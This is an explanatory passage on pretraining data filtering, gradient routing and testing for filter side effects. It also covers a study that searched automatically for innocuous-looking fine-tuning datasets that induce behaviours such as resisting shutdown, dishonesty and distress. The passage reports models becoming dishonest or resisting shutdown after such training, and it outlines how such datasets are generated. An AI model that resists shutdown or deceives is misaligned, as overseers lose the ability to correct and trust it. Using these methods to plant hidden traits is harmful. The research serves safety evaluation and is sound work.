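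Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave a model four modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer can keep or remove each module, so one training run yields 16 versions of the model. Filtering would take a separate training run for each version.

After removal, each model was scored on how well it still predicted text on the removed subjects. A score of 0.60 means that its loss on that text matched that of an unfiltered model 60% of the way through training, so a lower score means that less remained. When only half of the data had labels, gradient routing scored 0.60 and filtering scored 0.85. With complete labels, the two methods performed about equally well.

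The modules do not isolate a subject perfectly. In the main experiment, text on the four subjects also updated the general part of the network about half the time, because blocking every such update would have made the model worse at the subjects when their modules were on. Roland and colleagues tested models with up to 5 billion parameters but did not train them to follow instructions, and that training might weaken the separation. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* adds that the company has not used the method in any production model, and that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

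The table compares the four methods. The last column counts only models trained from scratch.

| Method | What the model still sees | Side effect avoided | Cost | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token filtering | Everything except the flagged words, which loss masking leaves visible as context | Loss of harmless text in flagged documents | Labels for every token, and slightly weaker knowledge of related subjects | 1.8 billion parameters |
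| Tagging | All the text, with markers | Loss of the ability to recognise harm | A score for every text, and sometimes slower writing | 1.7 billion for harmful text, 12 billion for quality |
| Rewriting | The subject, in new words | Loss of whole subjects | A language model has to rewrite the text and may change facts | 1.7 billion for harmful text |
| Gradient routing | All the text | Permanent loss of useful knowledge, since the developer can keep the module for trusted users | Changes to the training program, and about 5% more computing in one test | 5 billion |

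Unlike those four methods, reweighting changes only how much each kept example counts. Developers can also combine methods, for example by rewriting documents that a filter flags and tagging those too harmful to rewrite.

### Measuring a filter's effects at small scale

The basic test compares a model trained on the filtered data with one trained on the full data and one trained after random deletion. For text, the random deletion should remove the same number of tokens as the filter, not the same number of documents, because a filter may remove longer documents than average, as the C4 word list did.

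Each kind of run needs repeating, with a new random selection each time for the random deletions. If scores vary between identical runs with a standard deviation σ, the difference between two averages of n runs each has a standard error of

σ√(2/n)

If the standard deviation between runs is 1 point, then with three runs of each kind the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so a difference of one point could easily be chance. Eight runs of each kind reduce the standard error to 0.5 points.

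That many runs are practical only with small models, and a problem may not show up in them. Roland and colleagues found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subjects grew with model size. They suspect that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger ones also learn facts specific to a subject. A side effect on rare facts may therefore be invisible at 50 million parameters but large at 5 billion. Developers can check for this by testing several sizes and seeing whether the gap widens.

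The choice of test matters too. Rathi and Radford found that their smaller models did too badly on medical exams, even without filtering, for the scores to show the effect of a filter. So they measured the models' loss on medical, biological and unrelated papers, which shows differences long before a model can answer exam questions.

An unfiltered run can also show that a filter isn't worth its side effects. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared web text at several stages of filtering with the unfiltered pool and concluded that pretraining is surprisingly resilient to low-quality text.

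### Counting what a filter removed

Counting phrases in a dataset takes much less compute than training a model on it. Maini and colleagues propose publishing a "data safety report card" with every dataset, showing how many documents received each harm score and how often phrases from 14 categories of harm occur per million tokens. A developer could count mentions of groups, dialects and subjects in the same way before and after filtering, then divide the second count by the first to get a keep rate for each.

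Counting each term separately misses losses that affect only a combination of terms, such as women on beaches. Checking pairs is harder, because 100 terms form 4,950 pairs. If each pair has a 1% chance of looking unusual by accident, about 50 will look unusual even when the filter is harmless. A developer can find the real losses by counting the suspicious pairs again in a fresh sample of the data.

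A developer can use keep rates only to decide where to look for side effects, so the people who read samples of the removed examples should also choose the behaviour tests. If a filter has removed many pages about same-sex marriage, for example, the tests should include questions about it.

### Testing behaviour far from the filtered subject

General tests can hide a loss in one subject, so tests of a filter that removes weapons-related biology should include questions about ordinary virology and immunology, and then about subjects that seem unrelated. Other tests should check whether the model can still recognise the filtered material and respond to it properly.

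Developers should repeat these tests after later training. Sam and colleagues tested their models straight after pretraining, after training to follow instructions, and again after fine-tuning on mathematics, and the safest starting time depended on the stage at which they tested. Testers should also vary the format of their prompts. Dubiński and colleagues made models misbehave by asking for answers in the format of the models' training data. They point out that different teams and outside suppliers contribute fine-tuning datasets in different formats, so a tester could try the same questions in each one.

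Nobody can test for every behaviour in advance. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which a dataset for teaching business skills made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, a side effect that a tester would have had little reason to look for.

### Searching for surprising side effects

Researchers knew of only a few dozen such datasets, most of them built by hand or found by accident. Ye and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, automated the search. They looked for datasets that cause a chosen behaviour, read like ordinary fine-tuning data and give a reader no reason to expect the behaviour. The eight behaviours included resisting shutdown, encouraging drunk driving, acting distressed and answering like someone from the nineteenth century.

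One of their search methods imitates evolution. A language model writes short descriptions of possible datasets and then generates about 150 questions and answers from each. The method fine-tunes a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on each dataset and scores the result. It keeps the best descriptions, has the language model make small changes to them, and repeats the process. A second method trains a model to write examples by rewarding it when they push Qwen towards the behaviour. The other two methods come from research on subliminal learning.

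A search like this can exploit weaknesses in the model that does the scoring. Ye and colleagues therefore had other, stronger models rescore the 9,119 candidates, and 6,575 still caused the chosen behaviour more often than normal. The examples in one of these are everyday questions unrelated to distress, but a model trained on them responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

The researchers then fine-tuned five other Qwen and Llama models on every dataset. For 72% of the datasets, the behaviour increased in all five. The share was 84% for datasets where language models had correctly predicted the effect and 53% for datasets where all three predicting models had been wrong. Surprising effects may therefore depend more on which model is fine-tuned.

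To test whether people could predict the effects, Ye and colleagues showed 64 of the datasets to machine-learning researchers, who chose from the list of eight behaviours. After excluding four people who failed an attention check, they had 168 predictions from 21 researchers. Many datasets caused more than one behaviour, so the table shows the results under two scoring methods.

| | Named any behaviour the dataset caused | Named the behaviour it was built to cause |
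|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The first column overstates the language model's skill. When GPT-5.6 Sol didn't name the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets caused, so giving that answer every time would have been right more often than the researchers were. The second column is better evidence that the model could tell the datasets apart, and its lead is larger there. Larger language models were not always better at the task.

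Ye and colleagues generated all of this data artificially, and the datasets are tiny compared with those that companies use. Many of the effects were modest, and some did not reappear when the researchers trained a model on the same data again.

The study examines the effects of training on data, not of removing it. One of its four search methods resembles filtering because it writes no new examples. It scores each example in an ordinary dataset by how much more likely a model is to give that answer when told to have the trait, and keeps only the highest-scoring examples. It produced one dataset for each of eight behaviours, and four of these datasets passed the second round of scoring. To predict a filter's side effects, a language model would have to compare the kept set with the removed set, because it is hard to tell from the kept set alone what is missing. Ye and colleagues did not test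 whether models can do this.
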